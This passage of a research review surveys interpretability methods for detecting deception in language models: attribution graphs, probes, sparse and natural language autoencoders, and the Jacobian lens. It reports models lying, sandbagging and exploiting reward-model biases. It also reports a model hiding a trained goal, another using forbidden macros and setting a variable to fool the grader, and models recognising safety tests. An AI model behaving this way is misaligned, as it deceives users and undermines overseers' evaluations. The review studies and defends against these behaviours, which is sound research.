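Much of the work happened at a few fixed tokens that the chat format places between the question and the reply. The researchers applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers to see which words the model was leaning towards. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared at these tokens before the reply had begun. The researchers then disabled parts of the network in turn, averaging over 200 examples, and inferred the following steps:

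1. Around layer 10, the fixed tokens attend to the subject of the question, "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they attend to the words that ask for a lie.
3. MLP layers at these tokens, up to about layer 15, help to form the false answer. Without them, the model often told the truth.
4. Around layer 13, the last token before the reply reads the result.

Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the level of hallucination. In one example, the model was told to give an untruthful answer about Jeff Bezos and described him as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads zeroed, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

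This account traces the process from the prompt to the false answer, but nobody was deceived, because the user had asked for a falsehood. The 12 heads might only carry the instruction to lie. If so, the model would answer truthfully without them for the same reason it would if the prompt had never mentioned lying.

Huan and colleagues also tested a simulated salesperson that had a motive to mislead but was not told to. Steering it towards honesty made it more honest but reduced its sales, though this trade-off was better than the one from changing its prompt. This suggests that researchers can influence motivated lying by intervening inside the model, but Huan and colleagues did not trace how the sales goal produced a particular false claim.

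### Working backwards from a user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues studied an arithmetic case in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which no one asked the model for a falsehood. The model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model cannot compute this cosine directly, but it wrote out a calculation and gave 0.8 as the intermediate value. According to the attribution graph, it got 0.8 by working backward, dividing the user's 4 by 5.

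Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its written calculation to reach the new answer. On a problem the model could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real computation, and the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

This is good evidence for a selection step, since the model chose an intermediate value to fit a desired result and presented it as a calculation. There is less evidence for the other parts. If the model couldn't compute the cosine, it may have had no true value to hide. The user's answer affected the output, but perhaps only as a number, without the model representing what the user would come to believe. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because it treats attention patterns as fixed.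 Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features for sycophancy or for using hints were involved. They also had a clear guess about what they would find, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have.

### Features for secrecy and deception

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) applied attribution graphs to deception more directly. The researchers used Qwen3-4B and an existing set of transcoders, one for each layer. Each of their 100 prompts contained a secret string and stated, in varying words, that it had to stay hidden. The user then asked for it. The researchers counted a reply as deceptive unless it revealed the string.

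To find relevant features, the researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "private" and followed the graph's connections to the output. They noted features related to secrecy, concealment or negation, and kept those that could reverse a reply when steered. This produced a list of 112 features, a few of them repeated under different names. Each of the ten most frequent was active on 55 to 95 of the prompts.

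The researchers then mapped the connections among these ten features, keeping those present in at least 30% of the prompts. "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" each fed into six of the ten, compared with an average of 1.6. Their position in the model explains some of this, because a feature can feed only into later layers. "Obscuring information" is in layer 23, with six of the ten after it, while "data privacy/secrets" is in layer 31, with none after it. But another feature in layer 23 fed into none of those six, so position isn't the whole explanation.

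For a feature with activation x, the steered values were:

strengthened: x + 5x = 6x

weakened: x − 5x = −4x

The table shows how often steering reversed the reply in the intended direction.

| Features steered | Weakened: withheld to revealed | Strengthened: revealed to withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most frequent | 100% | 21% |
| Two central features | 100% | 17.3% |
| Pairs from the other eight, on average | 45.8% | 3.7% |

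The pairs in the last row served as controls for the two central features. For the full set of ten, the controls were random groups of ten from the rest of the list, and steering the most frequent features had significantly more effect. Because the researchers had already linked all the control features to secrecy, the results show that some of these features matter more than others, but not how they compare with unrelated features.

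Strengthening the ten features also unintentionally caused half of the replies that had withheld the string to reveal it. Steering this strong may work partly by disrupting the model. If the disruption weakened the instruction's effect, the model could easily reveal the string, since it is in the prompt and the user has just asked for it.

This task is also a doubtful stand-in for strategic lying. Lim and colleagues define deception as deliberately withholding information when explicitly instructed to, so a reply such as "I can't tell you that" would count, although it is honest and creates no false belief. The prompt supplies the goal. It also mentions hiding, so features for hiding could be active even if the model deceived no one. Pandey found that sycophancy and instructed lying shared 25% to 74% of their top heads in seven models, which is some reason to expect overlap between instructed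 and uninstructed falsehoods. But sycophancy isn't necessarily strategic either.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested deception features on lies that models told without being asked to. They wrote a transcript of a party game with secret factions and stopped it where the other players demanded to know which faction the model belonged to. The model played the hidden leader of one faction and would probably lose if it admitted this. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

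The researchers examined some of these lies with a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Automatically labelled features such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive. Only one of the features they expected to see, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered more than 100 deception-related features, but none stopped the model from lying about its faction, even at the lowest setting. Steering banana features in the same way could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool itself seems to have worked.

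These experiments were preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models, and the game has the same role-play problem as other fictional tests. They still give reason to be cautious about feature labels. A feature's label usually describes the texts on which it is most active, and a text about deception is rarely written by someone who is deceiving the reader. A model could lie without activating its concept of lying, just as a person can use grammar without thinking about nouns. The prompts in the Qwen3-4B study explicitly mentioned hiding, so the activation of secrecy features there is less surprising.

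In another experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that unlabelled feature activations could separate replies that carried out an insider trade from refusals. The experiment did not test whether the activations could separate lies from admissions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the features that differed most concerned subjects such as securities regulation and code for executing trades, so the separation may largely reflect what the replies were about.

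### A model trained to have a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a goal that was absent from the prompt, so that they could study it. Developers often use reward models to score an assistant's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents about 52 invented biases of such models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained Claude to exploit 47 of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

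Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features for this model and found one that represented the invented biases. It was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as conversations with an assistant. When they removed the formatting but kept the questions, it was active on only one. They concluded that training had tied the concept to the assistant character.

They then traced three biased replies. In the first, the model added a verse about its own poem, which was one of the biases it had only read about. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. In the second, the user asked about law schools, and the model ended its answer with irrelevant advice, mentioning the emergency number 9-1-1 in 42% of samples and voting in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

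In the third case, the model named chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The bias features had only a weak influence, and most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary recipe features. Training had apparently also created a direct habit of recommending chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A goal and a habit can therefore act together to produce the same word, which would make it harder to infer intent from behaviour.

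These experiments give the clearest causal evidence for a goal that influences replies without appearing in them. But the researchers did not trace a reply in which the model denied its goal, which would have been closer to deception. The transcoder's training data also included the documents about the invented biases, which probably made it easier to learn a feature for those biases. An auditor could not count on having such documents if a goal had developed without anyone describing it.

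Marks and colleagues also used the model in a blind auditing game, in which four teams tried to discover its objective. The teams had different access:

| Access | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (two teams) | Both quickly found features about reward-model biases and uncovered the objective |
| Training data and unrestricted sampling, but no sparse autoencoders | Uncovered the objective by writing the start of the model's reply |
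| Ordinary access through the programming interface | Failed |

The third team wrote the start of the model's reply, made to look like private notes on what the model should avoid mentioning, and let the model continue. This method did not require interpreting the model's activations, so features were useful but not essential.

The teams in the game differed in their members as well as their tools, so the results don't show exactly how much features helped. In a later, non-blind comparison of eight techniques, analysis of features and analysis of the training data were the most effective. Keyword searches of the data worked only if the investigator already knew what to look for, whereas features could point to the subject. But the biases were spelled out in the data, and a real developer might have no such documents to find.

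### Audiences, incentives and unprompted deception

None of the circuits above clearly includes a representation of the audience. Shkolnikov reports experiments on two families of open models that give direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. He also found deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that others had proposed for it. The evidence about the recipient's knowledge concerns only the model's preferences, while a circuit account would also have to identify the features or heads that represent the recipient. He adds that even a deceptive mechanism would not show that the model came up with the goal or strategy itself, since either could come from its training data or the prompt.

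Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied deception that arises from incentives without an instruction to deceive. They placed four open reasoning models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, in five situations. In one, a financial adviser earns the highest commission on the product that is worst for the client. In another, a car seller knows of defects that the buyer does not. They knew the full facts of each case, so they could label the outcome mechanically.

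The researchers also used sentence-level causal analysis to look for the point where a model commits to deceiving. They sampled 50 continuations from just before a sentence and 50 from just after it, and called the sentence a commitment point if it raised the probability of deception by more than 30 percentage points. The share of deceptive cases with such a point ranged from 16% in GPT-OSS-20B to 58% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, the first one appeared a little after the middle of the reasoning. This partly solves the problem of where to start tracing, but many deceptive cases had no commitment point.

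At each commitment point, the researchers took the deceptive sentence and an honest alternative that followed the same earlier reasoning. They replaced the activations of some attention heads with those from the honest version, a method called patching, and measured the probability the model then gave the deceptive sentence. They chose the heads using a card game that involves bluffing, and selected 8 to 128 of them depending on the model, or 0.8% to 8.3% of the total. Patching these heads reduced the probability by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four situations. Patching random heads usually had an effect below 15%.

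The transfer between situations is the best evidence so far that different unprompted deceptions share components, but the heads may not be specific to deception. They might carry whatever decision the model has just reached, honest or not. The researchers ran controls with random heads and with activations from unrelated deceptive cases, but did not test whether the same heads could switch the model between two equally honest decisions. They also labelled deception by outcome. In a maze task where a guide earns money for each instruction, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide made a mistake.

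Patching measured the probability of a given sentence, so the researchers also tested whether they could change what a model went on to write. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering the selected heads for 50 tokens reduced the average rate of deception from 63.0% to 51.9%. They deliberately kept this intervention brief, and the model could still return to deception later.

Studies have found causal evidence for three parts of deception inside models: information about what is true, a trained-in goal, and steps that select a false answer. Evidence for the fourth part, information about the audience, is more limited and concerns the model's preferences. These findings come from different models and tasks, and none of the studies identifies all four parts in one model and shows them working together.

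Merrill and Srivastava come closest to explaining a deception that arose without instruction, but they identify attention heads near the decision and don't trace the path from the incentive in the prompt to the misleading statement. The other studies don't trace such a path for uninstructed deception either, though a laboratory's own reports or less prominent work may do so.

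## Methods that read a model's state without tracing its circuits

Several methods try to read directly from a model's activations whether it represents an answer as false or its situation as a test. This may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release the model, even if nobody can trace the full circuit that led from this information to the output. These methods take less work per prompt than attribution graphs, and Anthropic has used some of them to audit new models before release.

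### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation vector x, usually from the residual stream at one layer, and estimates the probability that the text has some property, such as being deceptive:

p = σ(x · w + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To choose the weights w and the offset b, researchers collect N examples labelled y = 1 (deceptive) or y = 0 (honest) and minimise:

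−(1/N) · Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ · ‖w‖²

The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. A trained probe needs only one dot product per token, so it takes little enough compute to run on every response a model gives.

Natural examples of strategic deception are scarce, so researchers train probes on simpler examples and hope the probes will also detect strategic deception. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on pairs of simple factual statements. The probes also worked in more realistic scenarios, including insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

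*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) applied the same kind of probe to a deception that nobody had trained into the models. Some models answer harmful requests with instructions that look dangerous but deliberately don't work. For example, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, described how to make two chemicals that do not exist. Such answers plausibly count as strategic deception, since they serve the aim of not helping a malicious user. They fooled every automated judge the researchers tried.

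To check that their probe detected deliberate falsehood, the researchers gave QwQ-32B maths problems and told it to answer wrongly. Sometimes it answered correctly anyway. The probe reliably separated these correct answers from the deliberate errors. Both followed the same instruction, so the probe could not have separated them just by detecting it. The probe scored the fake harmful answers similarly to the deliberate errors.

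### Detection rates and false alarms

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a probe with a high AUROC may still miss most deception at any threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

For example, *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of a Gemini agent through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on the smaller model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

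Suppose a company uses such a probe to monitor a million neutral turns and 100 runs that contain falsification. It would catch about 57 of the 100 runs with 20,000 false alarms at the first threshold, and about 19 with 10,000 false alarms at the second. The probe might help to select transcripts for a closer look, but its alarms would be weak evidence by themselves.

The probe in this experiment read another model's representation of Gemini's text, not Gemini's own activations. This approach is useful for monitoring a model whose activations are unavailable, but it cannot show what Gemini represented when falsifying something.

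Probes can also fail when the style of the text changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with an AUROC above 0.96 on standard benchmarks were very fragile under such changes, and seemed more so in larger models. Training the probes on more varied styles raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98 in models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, so the apparent effect of size had come from the narrow training data.

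Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on deceptive and honest arguments. Their probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. They also looked for further directions that encode deception. After training a probe, they removed its direction from every activation and trained another on what remained:

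x′ = x − (x · ŵ) · ŵ, where ŵ is w scaled to length 1

They could repeat this about 20 times in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 times in the 14-billion-parameter version before the information ran out. One probe therefore finds only one of many directions that distinguish the two kinds of text. Some of these directions may reflect side effects of deception, such as a change in tone.

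### Lies that training has put there

The largest test of probes covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors:

- an Apollo-style probe
- a new probe trained on transcripts in which someone asks the model whether it lied
- a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions
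- a language model that reads the written reasoning

When prompts induced the lies, all four worked better on more capable models.

The researchers then trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. The models' written reasoning revealed the behaviour, which was evidence that the denials were lies. The three detectors that did not read this reasoning had typical balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained lies, the Apollo-style probe scored 0.52 and the new probe 0.65. The detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

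The failure came partly from the type of lie and partly from the training. In one family of models, which secretly adapted answers to the user's gender, the Apollo-style probe also failed when the researchers induced the same lie with a prompt. The new probe detected the prompted lie well and failed only after training. That failure matters because safety researchers worry most about lies that a model learns in training.

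A detector can also look worse than it is because the labels are wrong. If researchers train a model to call the sky green, it may come to represent the sky as green, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence in most that the models believed the opposite of what they said. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, had already raised the same concern about test cases.

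More flexible detectors have not solved the problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a response was a lie. Training on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but AUROC on the other half was only 0.70 to 0.75. A detector trained on models that denied they could read text pictures transferred well to models that hid their skill at chess. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. The detectors seem to have learned to recognize particular kinds of lie rather than a general sign of deceit.

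### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can read information that the model does not use, such as the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3's couplets. Even if the model does use the information, it may use a different direction from the probe's direction w.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is d + n, where d is 1 for deceptive text and 0 for honest text, and n is unrelated variation. The second is n. The best probe is w = (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first and leaves d. This probe classifies perfectly, yet half its weight is on a coordinate that deception does not affect. Steering along w would change both coordinates and might disrupt whatever n controls. If no later component uses the first coordinate, changing d has no effect on the output.

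In the study of fake harmful answers, steering the models along the probe's direction changed how dishonestly they behaved. The information the probe detects, or something closely tied to it, therefore affected the answers. The experiment did not show which components use that information.

### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Training a probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so some researchers hoped that a classifier built on a few of those features would rely on the intended concept rather than on accidental patterns. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B by using such classifiers to detect harmful requests.

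The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, including new jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safeguards) and prompts that contained harmful text but asked for something innocent. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on this test set, while the best single autoencoder feature did worse. Combining five or more features almost closed the gap on familiar kinds of prompts, but these combinations transferred less well to new kinds, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

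Fine-tuning the autoencoders on chat data improved the results but did not eliminate the gap. The features also helped the researchers notice that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences, which probably made the ordinary probes more reliable too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods could also find such problems, and that adding autoencoders to a set of other classifiers gave no consistent improvement.

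Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test how well autoencoders capture a model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not produce classifiers that generalise better. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He and his colleagues had removed gender features from a classifier that predicted professions from biographies, and they had done so without labelled data that isolated gender. He acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

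Smith and colleagues replied, in effect, that developers need to detect harmful intent, and whatever the reason for the gap, the autoencoders were not the best tool for detecting it. But their result applies to a case with thousands of good labels, and no comparable set exists for strategic deception. A method that needs no labels has an advantage when researchers do not know what to look for, and this experiment could not measure that advantage.

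### Natural language autoencoders

The two modules of a natural language autoencoder both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to minimise the average error:

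L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its explanation leads to a better reconstruction. With h̄ for the average activation, the researchers measure success as:

share of variance explained = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

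This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This made the explanations readable, but also taught the verbaliser to write plausible guesses before it had learned much about activations. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

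The two modules could also have developed a private code, in which the wording carried information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

To test whether the model uses what an explanation describes, the researchers edited the text and converted both versions back into activations:

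Δ = AR(edited z) − AR(z)

They returned to the couplet about the carrot, where the explanation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. In that explanation, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", then steered Claude Opus 4.6 along Δ at the newline alone. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The result is still causal evidence that Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme.

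### Unspoken awareness of tests

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. One Anthropic test checks whether a model resorts to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer without mentioning a test in the transcript, but the autoencoder's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

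Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured how common this was. They read the activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and flagged the response as showing awareness if a language model judged that any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its written output. As a control, they examined 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work and flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

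A response counts as aware if any one of its 50 explanations refers to a test, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, about 5% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The researchers therefore checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they steered Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away from it. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, it stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise.

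These checks make it likely that the explanations reflect something about test awareness, but they don't show how often it occurs. The measure also missed some cases. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number that openly mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Even tokens right next to an open mention had explanations that did not refer to it.

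It's also unclear what awareness means on some benchmarks. The researchers treated an explanation that described a "GPQA-style question" as a sign of awareness. GPQA is a well-known set of science problems, and a model could recognise the style of its questions without concluding that anyone was watching its behaviour.

### Finding a hidden goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the method with others on the model that Marks and colleagues trained to get high scores from reward models. They gave an automated investigator, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, different combinations of tools. The investigator succeeded if it found that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented biases.

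Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could identify this cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, whichever other tools investigators combined them with. Their features represented individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Earlier sparse autoencoders had represented that idea only when researchers trained them on the documents that described the biases.

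The natural language autoencoder didn't need those documents, but it had other advantages. Its modules started as copies of the flawed model, so they already contained knowledge of the biases. The researchers also applied it just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had located the relevant features. A version trained two thirds of the way through the network produced text that described particular habits but not the reward models behind them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

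Simpler methods sometimes worked as well as the autoencoder. When investigators were limited to searching the first stage of the training data, which contained the documents, they often found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause.

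### Explanations that sound right

The explanations often contain false details. For the carrot couplet, some referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that did not exist. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but they can't use the prompt to check a claim that the model wants to mislead a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a claim is reliable. Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to show whether an individual claim was true. These findings all concern claims about the prompt, and they may not hold for claims about what the model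 believes or intends.

Because the verbaliser is itself a language model, it has much more capacity than a linear probe to add inferences of its own. Given an activation about a suspicious email, for example, it might infer that the model suspected a test because a model probably would, even if this one had not. The researchers therefore treat the explanations as hypotheses and check important ones by other means.

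Compute also limits the method. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, and covered a single layer. After training, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts fully.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is an attempt to read out words that a model is ready to say but may never say. In the study of instructed lies, Huan and colleagues had applied the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate layers, which assumes that those layers represent words in the same way as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for the differences between layers by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the final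 layer. With h_ℓ,t for the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, they computed:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

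The output is a ranked list of words. Averaging separates an activation's general effect on what a model is likely to say from its effect in one context. For example, a representation of "spider" might raise the score of "spider" in many contexts, but raise the score of "eight" only when someone asks about legs. The average would keep most of the effect on "spider" and little of the effect on "eight".

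Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, and its answer was just the count. As it counted, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code and a malicious instruction hidden in search results.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses these representations. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is present in this form, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed all such representations, Claude could still write fluently and recall simple facts but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

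This supports using the lens to study deliberate reasoning, but if most of a model's processing takes place outside these representations, the lens could miss a learned habit of misleading users. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next word.

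In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement called the J++ lens. Some positions in the original average contribute very noisy gradients. The new version groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate matrix J_ℓ,c for each cluster c, and combines them with learned weights:

J_ℓ = Σ_c α_c · J_ℓ,c

In practice, the weights mainly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it like the original. In the team's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but the team presents the work as preliminary.

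### Readings in Anthropic's audits

Internal readings have been most useful for suggesting where auditors should look. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations of the model's internal state mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. This led them to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with replies still in the original language.

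In another case, the instructions for a training task forbade Claude Mythos Preview from using macros. It used one anyway, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Both facts were visible in the code. The explanations added a possible motive by describing the variable as a trick to mislead whatever would grade the task. The model's written output contained no such reasoning.

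The researchers tested this kind of reasoning causally only in a simpler setting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often; random steering had less effect. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

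Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens in safety tests and found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output did not mention them. They also found "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. Removing these representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown, which is stronger evidence than the lens readings alone.

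### What a reading leaves unexplained

The table compares these methods with attribution graphs. Without published sizes for Anthropic's models, it isn't possible to rank all the entries.

| Method | Largest models | Human effort | Labelled examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Open models of up to 1 trillion parameters | Low, once labels exist | Needed | Correlational unless researchers also intervene |
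| Sparse autoencoder as detector | Gemma 2 9B in the comparison with probes; Claude models in audits | Moderate, to interpret features | Needed only to choose features for a classifier | Correlational unless researchers steer the features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview | Moderate, to read and check explanations | Not needed | Correlational unless researchers edit the text and steer |
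| Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Low, to read lists of words | Not needed | Built from average causal effects; a particular case needs its own intervention |
| Attribution graph | Claude Opus 4.6 | High, often hours for one token | Not needed | Causal hypothesis that researchers test by steering |

Interventions can show that a representation matters without showing how it produced an action. For example, in one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

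The natural language autoencoder's explanations referred to deception only at the answer itself. Before that, they suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91", which the model had computed while reading the question, influenced its answer more than a competing feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

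The macro case has no comparable account of the mechanism. If the explanations were accurate, Claude Mythos Preview represented both an audience and a way to mislead it, representations that researchers tracing circuits have struggled to find in cases of deception. But the same explanations could have arisen if the model had added the variable out of habit and only represented its likely effect on a grader. Removing the representation of the grader and checking whether the model still wrote the variable would help distinguish these possibilities. Explaining how the representation led the model to write the variable would still require tracing the steps between them.

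## The dispute over whether small circuits are worth studying

Circuit research was meant to trace the steps between a model's representations and its actions, but researchers disagree about whether this is still a good use of their time. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which did much of the work on circuits, have both moved towards problems that can yield useful results sooner. Other researchers still aim for complete explanations, and some think these are closer than ever. The two sides disagree about both the internal structure of large networks and which work should come first.

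### Whether large networks have short explanations

A large network may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field has produced so little because it assumes such an explanation exists. A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for more interpretability research and said he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

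The critics may be right, given how much information a large model holds. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, about as much as 230,000 books of 100,000 words each. If the model needs much of that information to behave as it does, any description a person could read must leave most of it out. On this view, researchers could explain induction heads because induction is simple, and their success is little evidence about behaviours that draw on large parts of the network. An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, compared the work on induction heads to reverse-engineering regex, the rules programmers use to search text for patterns, though its author admitted that this was a feeling and not an argument.

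Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, much as meteorologists forecast the weather from pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. Probes and steering vectors fit this approach because they use a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept such as honesty, and they don't require an account of how the network computes it.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite thesis, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They argue that how faithfully an explanation fits a model is well defined. The critics could accept much of this, though, because a faithful explanation could still be too long to be useful.

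A better reply is that researchers rarely need to explain a whole network. Arora and colleagues found a circuit for subject-verb agreement that used about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons. Someone investigating one false statement would similarly need to explain only the parts of the network that produced it. The critics can answer that agreement is another simple behaviour. A short, tested explanation of a complex behaviour would be strong evidence against their view, but the studies of deception have not yet produced one.

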